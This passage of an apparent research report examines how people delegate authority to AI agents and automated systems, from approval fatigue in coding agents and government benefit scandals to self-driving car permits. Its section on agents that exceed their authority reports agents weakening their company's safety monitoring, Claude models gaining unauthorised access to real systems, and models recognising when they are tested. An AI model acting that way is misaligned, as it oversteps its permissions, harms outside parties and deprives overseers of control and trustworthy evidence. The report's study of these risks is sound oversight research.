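In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the finished code may not reveal that the agent opened a file of passwords along the way. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after adjustment for how often and how long developers had used agents,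 which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the permission prompt gave the user little information to judge, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do. In 80, or 28%, the user had turned on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. That share is close to the 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions that start with permission checks switched off. The two figures may cover different tools, but because they are similar, the damage reports are weak evidence that automatic approval is more dangerous than approving by hand.

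A tired user can also give an agent permission permanently. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because users may be approving out of fatigue.

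Since August 2026, Anthropic has by default let an automated classifier handle many approvals on several of its plans. Anthropic reports that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers and, in an earlier test, 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded what users wanted. The programmer Simon Willison points to the 11% it missed but agrees that using the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. Anthropic sells the agent and commissioned the comparison. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

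Its evidence from real use is harder to interpret because users chose between manual approval and the classifier, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier.

### Regret after delegating

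Even when an agent does a job well, people may wish it had asked first. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, call this delegation regret. They had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how well it went, how much they trusted the agent, and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

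| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the students first, and all 20 named this as the riskiest part of the task. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have paused for a review. A user can therefore tell an agent to do something and still want to check the work before the agent acts.

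Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is both irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone are not enough. Submitting the wrong assignment would have been a more serious mistake than sending a clumsy email, but the agent only checked the files and left the submission to the student. This is plausible, but the email task also had the lowest success rating, so some of the lost trust may reflect the quality of the work. The researchers inferred regret from written answers to a question about the most confusing or risky part of each task, which makes complaints more likely.

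The result may help explain why few people in Wheeler's survey mentioned wanting an approval step. They may not think to ask for one until they have watched an agent act without it.

It also supports the proposal by Tomašev and colleagues that agents get confirmation before irreversible steps, which could reduce fatigue from frequent prompts too. If agents asked only before those steps, and the steps made up 0.8% of all actions as in Anthropic's sample, users would see about one prompt for every 125 actions and might read it. This would work only if the software could reliably recognise irreversible actions.

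### Agents that exceed their authority

An approval step protects only against actions that the agent submits for approval. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. ABC News reported that in two cases OpenAI described later that month, agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Nobody can calculate an error rate from such cases without knowing how many tasks OpenAI's agents completed over the same period, but the cases show that agents may not obey a limit that exists only in an instruction.

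Many users may not state any limits. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a search of 10,008 software projects in which fewer than 1% of agent configuration files declared any permission boundaries.

Anthropic's models have also gone beyond their authority. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports on a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off, so this rate is not an estimate of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

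Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of them but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. That case happened in January and came to light only in August, so for at least six months the company's record for that model looked better than it was. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

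### Trusting a record when the system changes

METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims that their developers and users do not want). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards and training. The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

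Their reason for agreeing matters to anyone who gives a system more authority because of its record. If a clerk has never stolen from the safe because he doesn't know the combination, his clean record is poor evidence of what he would do once he learned it. A model's record is similarly poor evidence of what a more capable successor would do, even if both have the same motives.

The protection that comes from AI systems' limited capabilities may already be weakening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic had also raised its own rating of misalignment risk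 from "very low" to "low".

Developers can test a new model before they give it more authority, but models increasingly recognise tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026, reported more signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such recognition may be more common than the company believes.

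Test recognition can make a track record much weaker evidence of reliability. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. After 300 tests without a failure, only about 60 are evidence of how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, so the 3/n bound on its error rate in those cases is 5% rather than 1%. If it recognises every test, the record gives no bound on that rate.

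A model could also look worse than it is because it believes it is in a test. In the four security cases, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. Claude might have been more careful if it had known the systems were real.

Records of ordinary use avoid part of this problem because the work is real and the agent has less reason to suspect a test. But they still leave out failures that nobody notices, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command shown on their screen.

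## Government systems that met resistance, and the rules that followed

While a programmer who dislikes what an agent has done can restrict it or stop using it, someone whom a government accuses of owing money because of an automated decision can only complain, appeal or sue. Courts, auditors and inquiries then investigate what usage logs don't show, such as who was harmed and who knew about it. Their reports mostly cover systems that became scandals, so they are better evidence of what provokes resistance than of how often automated decisions go wrong.

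Many of the objections concern contestability, which is a person's ability to find out why a decision affecting them was made, challenge it and have it corrected.

### Robodebt: an average as proof of debt

For years, Australia's welfare agency compared the earnings benefit recipients reported with the earnings employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch used to be the start of an inquiry, according to the overview of a royal commission, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to give details.

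Under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, launched in full in September 2016, recipients had to explain the mismatch themselves online. If they didn't, or if they confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year, and then calculated a debt.

Suppose Mia is out of work for 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no income and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. She then finds a job and earns $2,000 in each of the other 13 fortnights. Her income for the year is $26,000, which the system averages to $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150, the system calculates that she was overpaid $425 in each of the first 13 fortnights and owes $5,525. The tax record and the arithmetic are correct, but she owes nothing, because the law based the benefit on what a person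 actually earned in each fortnight.

The system soon sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers had reviewed in a year. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of recipients had made contact. People disputing a debt might need payslips from five years earlier, although the agency's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department itself had the power to demand the missing documents. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

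The first objection came in late 2014, almost two years before the launch, when lawyers in the social services department warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. From December 2016, journalists and welfare groups publicised wrong debts. Members of an appeals tribunal set aside some debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The government corrected those cases, did not appeal, and kept averaging, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish these rulings. In August 2018, an outside law firm drafted advice that the method was unlawful, but the department never had the draft finalised.

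Two recipients challenged the scheme in the Federal Court in 2019, which led the government to concede in November that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. The budget package that included the scheme was meant to save $1.7 billion. After the royal commission uncovered new information, the government agreed to pay more compensation. The additional amount is $475 million, on top of about $112 million distributed in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The court approved the settlement in June 2026, and SBS reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the money.

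### Michigan: fraud findings without an investigator

In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that could accuse a claimant of fraud, decide the case and start collecting the money, work that had previously required staff. Penalties could reach four times the disputed benefit. Like Robodebt, MiDAS sometimes spread earnings evenly over a period, and it treated unanswered questions as grounds for finding fraud. It often sent those questions to online accounts that people no longer checked.

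The state later reviewed its findings. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported in 2018 that 85% of the 40,195 findings MiDAS had made alone were wrong, along with 44% of another 22,589 in which an employee had played some part.

Claimants, their lawyers and a trade union fought MiDAS in court, mainly because the state had taken people's money without a fair hearing. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled for the claimants in summer 2022 (Michigan Public, 2022), and the state announced a $20 million settlement of a class action over the seizures the same year (State of Michigan, 2022). A court approved the settlement in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began. It covers about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024). The error rates imply about 44,000 wrong findings, but the settlement was only for people whose money the state first took after a cut-off date.

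### The Netherlands: a harsh rule and a secret model

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance, based on parents' estimates, and checked the claims afterwards. The *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, reports that the authority could not check claims on a large scale until 2011, when it introduced a self-learning model that picked out suspicious applications. The model used citizenship as one of its indicators and selected applicants of foreign origin for closer scrutiny.

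Officials then applied a rule known as "all or nothing". If a parent who had received €10,000 could not prove a contribution of €200, the authority demanded the whole €10,000, and it could go back five years. An anti-fraud team assumed that 80% of the recipients it dealt with were "bad". Between 2012 and 2019, officials labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent. A later review found 94% of these labels unjustified. That figure includes cases where officials had failed to record a reason or tell the parent what it was, so it doesn't show that 94% of the people had made no mistake.

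In this case, too, the government's own lawyer, the State Advocate, objected early, advising the authority in 2009 to assess each family individually. Some parents won in the lower courts, but the authority appealed, and the highest administrative court upheld the "all or nothing" approach until October 2019. Case managers warned about the effects, but these warnings either didn't reach senior managers or didn't change their minds. After a parliamentary inquiry, the government resigned in January 2021.

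Compensation has continued since. The finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), records that 69,577 parents had applied by the end of 2025 and that the state had recognised 43,753 as wronged. Those recognised received about €40,400 on average. Total payments exceed €1.7 billion, according to a government answer published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

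The Dutch state lost a court case over a separate system, SyRI, although no one had proved that the system had made a mistake. SyRI linked government records, such as those on work, tax and housing, to find people worth investigating for fraud. Teams from several agencies had previously done such investigations neighbourhood by neighbourhood. Civil rights groups, a council representing benefit recipients, two writers and a trade union federation sued the state. The Hague District Court (2020) accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to link data, but ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life.

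The state had kept the risk model secret so that people could not adapt their behaviour to it. As a result, the court could not check how the model worked or whether it discriminated, even though the state had used it only in "problem" districts. The law didn't require anyone to tell people the system had marked them as a risk, and a report could stay on file for two years. The state pointed out that analysts removed false positives before sending a report. The court considered this insufficient because the analysts' final selection was secret too.

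### England's exam grades: withdrawn within days

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, British exam regulators had to award grades without exams. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, they combined teachers' predictions and rankings of students with past results. In England, a school's past results strongly affected its students' grades. If nobody from a school had earned the top grade in a subject in recent years, its best student was unlikely to get one in 2020, however good. The model lowered almost 40% of teachers' assessments by at least one grade, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*.

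Students protested in the streets, and the government switched to teachers' grades four days after the A-level results came out. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS welcomes publication of OSR review*, the regulators had to abandon their algorithms because of "significant inconsistencies" in the results.

This was far quicker than the end of Robodebt, which took more than three years. Students all got their results on the same day and could compare them with what their teachers expected. Robodebt recipients received their letters separately, with no explanation of the calculation, so they could easily think the mistake was their own.

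The human alternative was also flawed, because teachers had been generous. About 38% of A-level grades in England were A or A*, compared with about 25% the year before, which was unfair to students in other years who competed for the same university places and jobs. In *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models*, the statistics regulator warned that public bodies had become less willing to use statistical models because they feared a backlash.

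### Two recent cases: Amsterdam and Medicare

Amsterdam tried to avoid the mistakes of the childcare affair when it built Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. It was designed to do the first sorting for caseworkers, who read every application and send doubtful ones to investigators. A 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw describes the project. The model used 15 characteristics and left out gender, nationality and age. It still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, so the developers reweighted its training data.

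In a 2023 pilot with about 1,600 real applications, the bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model wrongly flagged more Dutch people and more women. It also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did and was no better at finding real problems. The city dropped it in November 2023. A council representing benefit recipients had opposed the project throughout, asking why the city was using AI to look for wrongdoing among people with low incomes. That objection would have applied even to a more accurate model. But dropping the model did not change how caseworkers made decisions or remove any bias in them.

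In January 2026, the US federal Medicare programme began a trial called WISeR in six states. Medicare insures mainly people over 65, and its traditional version rarely required doctors to get approval before treatment. In the trial, companies use AI to review requests for selected procedures, such as knee surgery for arthritis and implanted nerve stimulators. Only a clinician can refuse a request. Doctors can skip the advance request, but then face a review before they are paid. The trial is due to last six years.

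Doctors, hospitals and members of Congress from both parties objected before the AI had reviewed any requests, so they were not reacting to its errors. Their main complaint was that the companies receive a share of the spending they prevent. In terms of the delegation models discussed earlier, the government hired an agent with a known bias. The critics also pointed to private Medicare plans, where such reviews are routine. KFF, a health research organisation, found that patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of these plans' refusals in 2023, but that 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

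### What people objected to

| Case | Inaccuracy | Burden of proof | Lack of contestability | Illegality | Rejection of the purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, conceded by the government | No |
| Michigan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, court ruled for claimants | No |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, highest court reversed itself | No |
| SyRI | Nobody could check | No | Yes | Yes, court struck down the law | In part |
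| England's exam grades | Yes | No | Yes | Lawsuits threatened | In part |
| Amsterdam | Yes, in the pilot | No | No | No | Yes |
| Medicare trial | Feared | Yes, on doctors | Feared | No | Yes |

In the three cases with the largest debts, the system or its operators were often wrong, and the accused had to prove the error. Each problem makes the other worse. An agency that has to prove a debt will find many of its own errors. If the accused has to disprove the debt instead, the agency will find only the errors that someone has the documents and stamina to contest.

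In surveys, people object to machines making any moral decisions. That objection is much less prominent in these cases, but this may be because courts and inquiries exclude it. A judge can set aside a debt because it is wrong or unlawful, but a debtor's dislike of computers is not grounds for doing so. People more often rejected a system's purpose where they could object before it was in full use, as in Amsterdam and the Medicare trial.

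### Algorithm, policy or missing staff

A clerk who followed the Robodebt rule with a calculator would have sent Mia the same demand for $5,525. In 2015, the department ran a similar version with staff in place of the online system. The main error was the decision to accept an average as proof, though the software also had faults, such as counting some earnings twice when an employer's name didn't match. The commission described the automation as fixed business rules and "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

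Removing staff made the bad rule much more harmful. It let the department apply the rule to hundreds of thousands of people, and it left Mia without a conversation in which she could have explained that she had been out of work. When the online system failed, the department had to bring in many temporary workers to handle enquiries, but it kept averaging.

The Dutch childcare affair was different because officials took part throughout. The model influenced whom they examined, and its use of nationality was discriminatory. But the debts were ruinously large because of the "all or nothing" rule, which people had devised and judges had approved. Keeping staff involved does little to protect people when the rules the staff must follow cause the harm.

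Michigan's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the lack of staff involvement mattered. If the 40,195 automatic findings had been wrong as often as those with some human involvement (44%), about 17,700 would have been wrong instead of about 34,200. By that estimate, full automation accounts for about half of the errors in those cases. The estimate overstates how much staff would have helped if they handled clearer cases, and their own error rate was still very high.

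England's regulators had no exams to return to, so they had to decide what the grading model should aim for. They chose to keep the overall distribution of grades close to that of earlier years. This protected the value of grades in general but disadvantaged strong students in weak schools. Better statistics could have reduced this conflict but not removed it.

Officials can also cause this kind of harm without an algorithm. In 2019 Norway's government admitted that its welfare agency had for years misapplied European rules on taking benefits abroad. Courts had wrongly jailed dozens of people as a result.

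### An automated decision that few people fight

Norway also has an automated system that provokes little protest. Its tax administration collects figures from employers and banks, calculates each person's tax and sends out a completed return. Since 2008, employees and pensioners who agree with the return have not had to reply, because silence counts as acceptance.

The Norwegian system closely resembles Robodebt, which also used employers' figures and went ahead when people didn't reply. But Norway calculates an annual tax from annual income, so it doesn't have to guess when someone earned the money. The return shows the figures and arrives within months, while people still have their records. They can correct it online, and many get money back. A wrong return is also an ordinary administrative matter, whereas MiDAS notices accused people of fraud.

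One system that drew few complaints is not enough to show which of these differences matters most, and Norwegians' high trust in government may partly explain why so few people complained. Errors can also go unreported, since someone who overlooks a missing deduction will pay too much tax without complaining. Still, the example is evidence against the idea that people resist government decisions simply because they are automated.

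### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The European Union's main rule on automated decisions is older than most of these scandals. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. As the Venice Commission explains, the exceptions are explicit consent, contracts that require such a decision, and decisions authorised by law. Safeguards still apply under these exceptions. With consent or a contract, for example, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

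The word "solely" leaves a gap. A bank could let software score applicants, have an employee reject everyone below a cutoff, and say that a person had decided. The claimants in the SyRI case argued that a risk report was already an automated decision, but The Hague District Court left the question open because it had enough other reasons to rule against the state.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed a gap in the rules on automated decisions. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA would not explain the score in detail and argued that it only supplied information, while the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no remedy, since the bank could not explain the score and the agency could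 say it had made no decision.

The ruling depends on who has real authority over a decision, not just formal authority. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. It is less clear how to treat an official whose decisions match a score in 80% of cases because, as with the bail judges, the official may agree with the score without relying on it.

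A phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month. In her case, the same court ruled in 2025 that people are entitled to an explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that a formula alone is not enough if the person can't understand it. This right is a more direct help to people contesting a decision than a human signature is.

### Article 14 of the AI Act and an understanding on weapons

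The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the design of "high-risk" systems, including those used to grant or reclaim public benefits, assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or grade students. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

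These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Even once Article 14 applies, it would probably not cover a European system like Robodebt. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, such as a rule for averaging income. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, covers automated processing of any kind.

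Australia's royal commission focused more on whether people can challenge a decision than on who makes it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended a clear route to review, a plain explanation of how each automated process works, and publication of business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government accepted all the recommendations fully or in principle, but promised only to consider a legal framework and an audit body.

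Governments have also begun to discuss reserving military decisions for people. In November 2026, Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after their talks contains this agreement. "Involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a list of targets in seconds.

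### Does required human oversight work?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they follow bad advice, override good advice and seldom notice when they are doing either. Green also argues that the policies make the problem worse by making flawed systems appear safe. An agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm because a person will check it, and then blame that person when it fails.

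Much of the evidence from experiments and courts supports the first point, as does a 2023 report by the news organisation ProPublica about the American insurer Cigna. According to the report, Cigna's doctors signed refusals that a computer had prepared, rejecting more than 300,000 claims over two months at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. If the figures are right, an insurer could satisfy a rule like Medicare's, which requires a clinician to make every refusal, with reviews too brief to count as examinations.

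One reply is that oversight fails because institutions organise it badly. In a 2023 paper on the AI Act, the legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes treating them with "institutionalised distrust". For example, they would have to justify their decisions, serve limited terms and sometimes decide in groups, and others would check their work. The available evidence also suggests that weak oversight can be better than none. Michigan's findings were wrong much less often when an employee took part, and the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County partly made up for a faulty score.

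Green's criticism is also weaker against human review that starts when someone objects. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong. A tired reviewer who reads all 1,000 and catches a tenth of the errors corrects five. Now suppose 20 of the 50 people with wrong decisions appeal, along with 30 people whose decisions were right, and they bring evidence that the system never had. A reviewer who reads only these 50 files and decides 80% of them correctly will correct about 16 errors. But the 30 people who don't appeal their wrong decisions get nothing, and in private Medicare plans people appeal an even smaller share of refusals. Appeals also change little if the agency treats each one as an isolated case, as Australia's did.

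Green proposes shifting the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works in practice, then submit its case for public approval. This would be slow, and an agency that found it too much trouble might keep a worse human process that nobody has tested. Amsterdam came close to following the proposal. It consulted the people concerned, compared the model with its caseworkers and published the result. The project failed, and it cost the city about half a million euros.

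## Licences that widen in steps: self-driving cars and medical AI

Amsterdam tested its model on real applications before relying on it, and dropped it when the results were poor. Regulators of self-driving cars and some medical AI require such tests, so a company must produce evidence before its system may do more.

### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels.

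| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Warns or helps for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and takes over whenever necessary |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | May look away, but must take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions, and stops safely if it can't continue | Nothing, within those conditions |
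| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing |

The levels describe what a system is designed to do, not how well it does it, so a dangerous robotaxi can still be level 4. Companies don't have to move through the levels in order. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, once tested a highway system that needed a person ready to take over. It dropped the idea after videos from 2013 showed employees using their phones or sleeping in moving cars. Since then it has put a trained specialist behind the wheel during testing and run the cars with nobody behind the wheel afterwards.

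### California's three permits

In California a company must test its cars with a safety driver, then test them without one, and only then apply to offer a commercial service. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, sets out the current rules. Each testing phase must cover 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. The company must also present a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. A second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether the company may carry paying passengers.

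Meeting the mileage requirement is weak evidence by itself that a car is safe. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas it serves have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average driver would complete 50,000 miles without one about 83% of the time, and a car ten times as dangerous would do so about 15% of the time. A company would need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show, using the 3/n bound, that its car is no worse than the average driver. The decision to admit a car depends much more on the safety case, which the company writes.

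Monitoring after admission is therefore important. Under the 2026 rules, companies must report system failures, hard braking and stuck cars, as well as crashes. These events are more common than injuries, so they can reveal a problem sooner. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). If the DMV is worried, it can limit how many cars operate, where, how fast and in what weather, without withdrawing the permit.

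### How Cruise lost its driverless permits

In August 2023, the CPUC authorised Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to run its driverless service in San Francisco (KQED, *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*). On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian, who fell in front of a Cruise car. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, moving about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph.

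Cruise met DMV officials the following day. According to the order, the video the officials saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise didn't mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that employees had tried to show the whole video but that connection problems had probably kept officials from seeing it. It also found that nobody from Cruise had pointed out the second movement.

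On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits but still allowed the company to test with a safety driver (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The DMV set no time limit on the suspension, and Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problems to get the permits back. Within days Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere (Hull and Welch, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*, 2023). It later resumed testing with people at the wheel but never regained the permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

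The crash showed that a Cruise car might start driving with a person underneath it. Every car running the same software may share that fault, whereas a similar mistake by one human driver is little reason to take other drivers off the road. A single crash is still weak evidence of a fleet's crash rate, and a human driver caused the first collision.

The DMV's other reason for the suspension, that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, matters even more for delegation in stages. Most of the evidence for moving a car to the next stage comes from the company that wants to move it. If the company leaves out an important part of one crash, the regulator has reason to doubt its reports on all the others. This time, the DMV learned of the omission from another agency. To get honest records, a regulator needs some independent evidence, such as police reports, and needs to penalise concealment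 more heavily than the crash itself.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars have had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have over the same distance. The approximate counts below are calculated from the differences it publishes.

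| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| An airbag deployment | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |

The human figures come from police crash records and traffic estimates for the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because US regulators estimate that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

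Waymo has an interest in the result, but federal rules require it to report these crashes, other researchers can download the data, and Waymo has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. Choosing the right comparison is a harder problem. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, while a passenger may be choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver. Insurance data allow a comparison with newer cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models, although some of those drivers were presumably drunk or distracted.

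The record also covers a limited kind of driving. Analysts object that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). None of the five areas gets much snow. Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a reliable result. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its fatality rate was no higher than that of US drivers.

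Crash statistics also miss dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin. Still, about 80% fewer injuries over this distance is strong evidence that the cars are safer than the average driver on the city streets they serve.

### Has public trust followed the record?

AAA, the American motoring organisation, has polled US drivers about self-driving cars for years. In 2016 about three-quarters were afraid to ride in one (Augusta Free Press, *American drivers conflicted about self-driving cars*). The share was 55% in 2022, 68% in 2023 and 66% in 2024 (Telematics Wire, *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*). In 2025 it was about 60%, and 13% said they would trust such a car, up from 9% a year earlier (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). That year 74% of drivers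 knew about robotaxis, but 53% said they would not choose to ride in one (eDriving, *13% of US drivers would trust riding in self-driving vehicles*).

Trust has not followed the safety record closely. The largest change was a 13-point rise in fear between 2022 and 2023. The Cruise crash did not cause it, because AAA published the 2023 figure in March of that year, before the crash. In the first poll after the crash, fear was slightly lower. Trust grew a little in 2025, but about four-fifths of Waymo's miles came after that poll, so a newer one might show a bigger change.

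AAA asked about self-driving cars in general, so its polls don't prove that the public is wrong about Waymo. In Lee and See's terms, the question has poor resolution, because a driver has to give the same answer for a company with a good record and a company with none. People can also fear something they know is safe, as many airline passengers do.

Nearly 150,000 people rode with Waymo in Dallas between February and early August 2026, so a service can grow even while half of drivers say they would avoid it. These riders had joined a waiting list, so they were probably more willing than most. California's permits do not depend on public trust. A passenger who can't assess a safety case has to trust the DMV to do so, which is another reason the Cruise video mattered.

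### An AI that diagnoses eye disease without a doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system that could screen patients for a disease without a doctor interpreting the images. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can lead to blindness. A clinic employee photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

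The software went through a 900-patient trial instead of a period of supervised use. The trial compared its answers with experts' readings of more detailed images. The trial's designers required in advance that the software detect more than 85% of patients with the disease and clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It detected about 87% and cleared about 90%. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the software would miss about 13 of them and refer about 90 healthy people unnecessarily.

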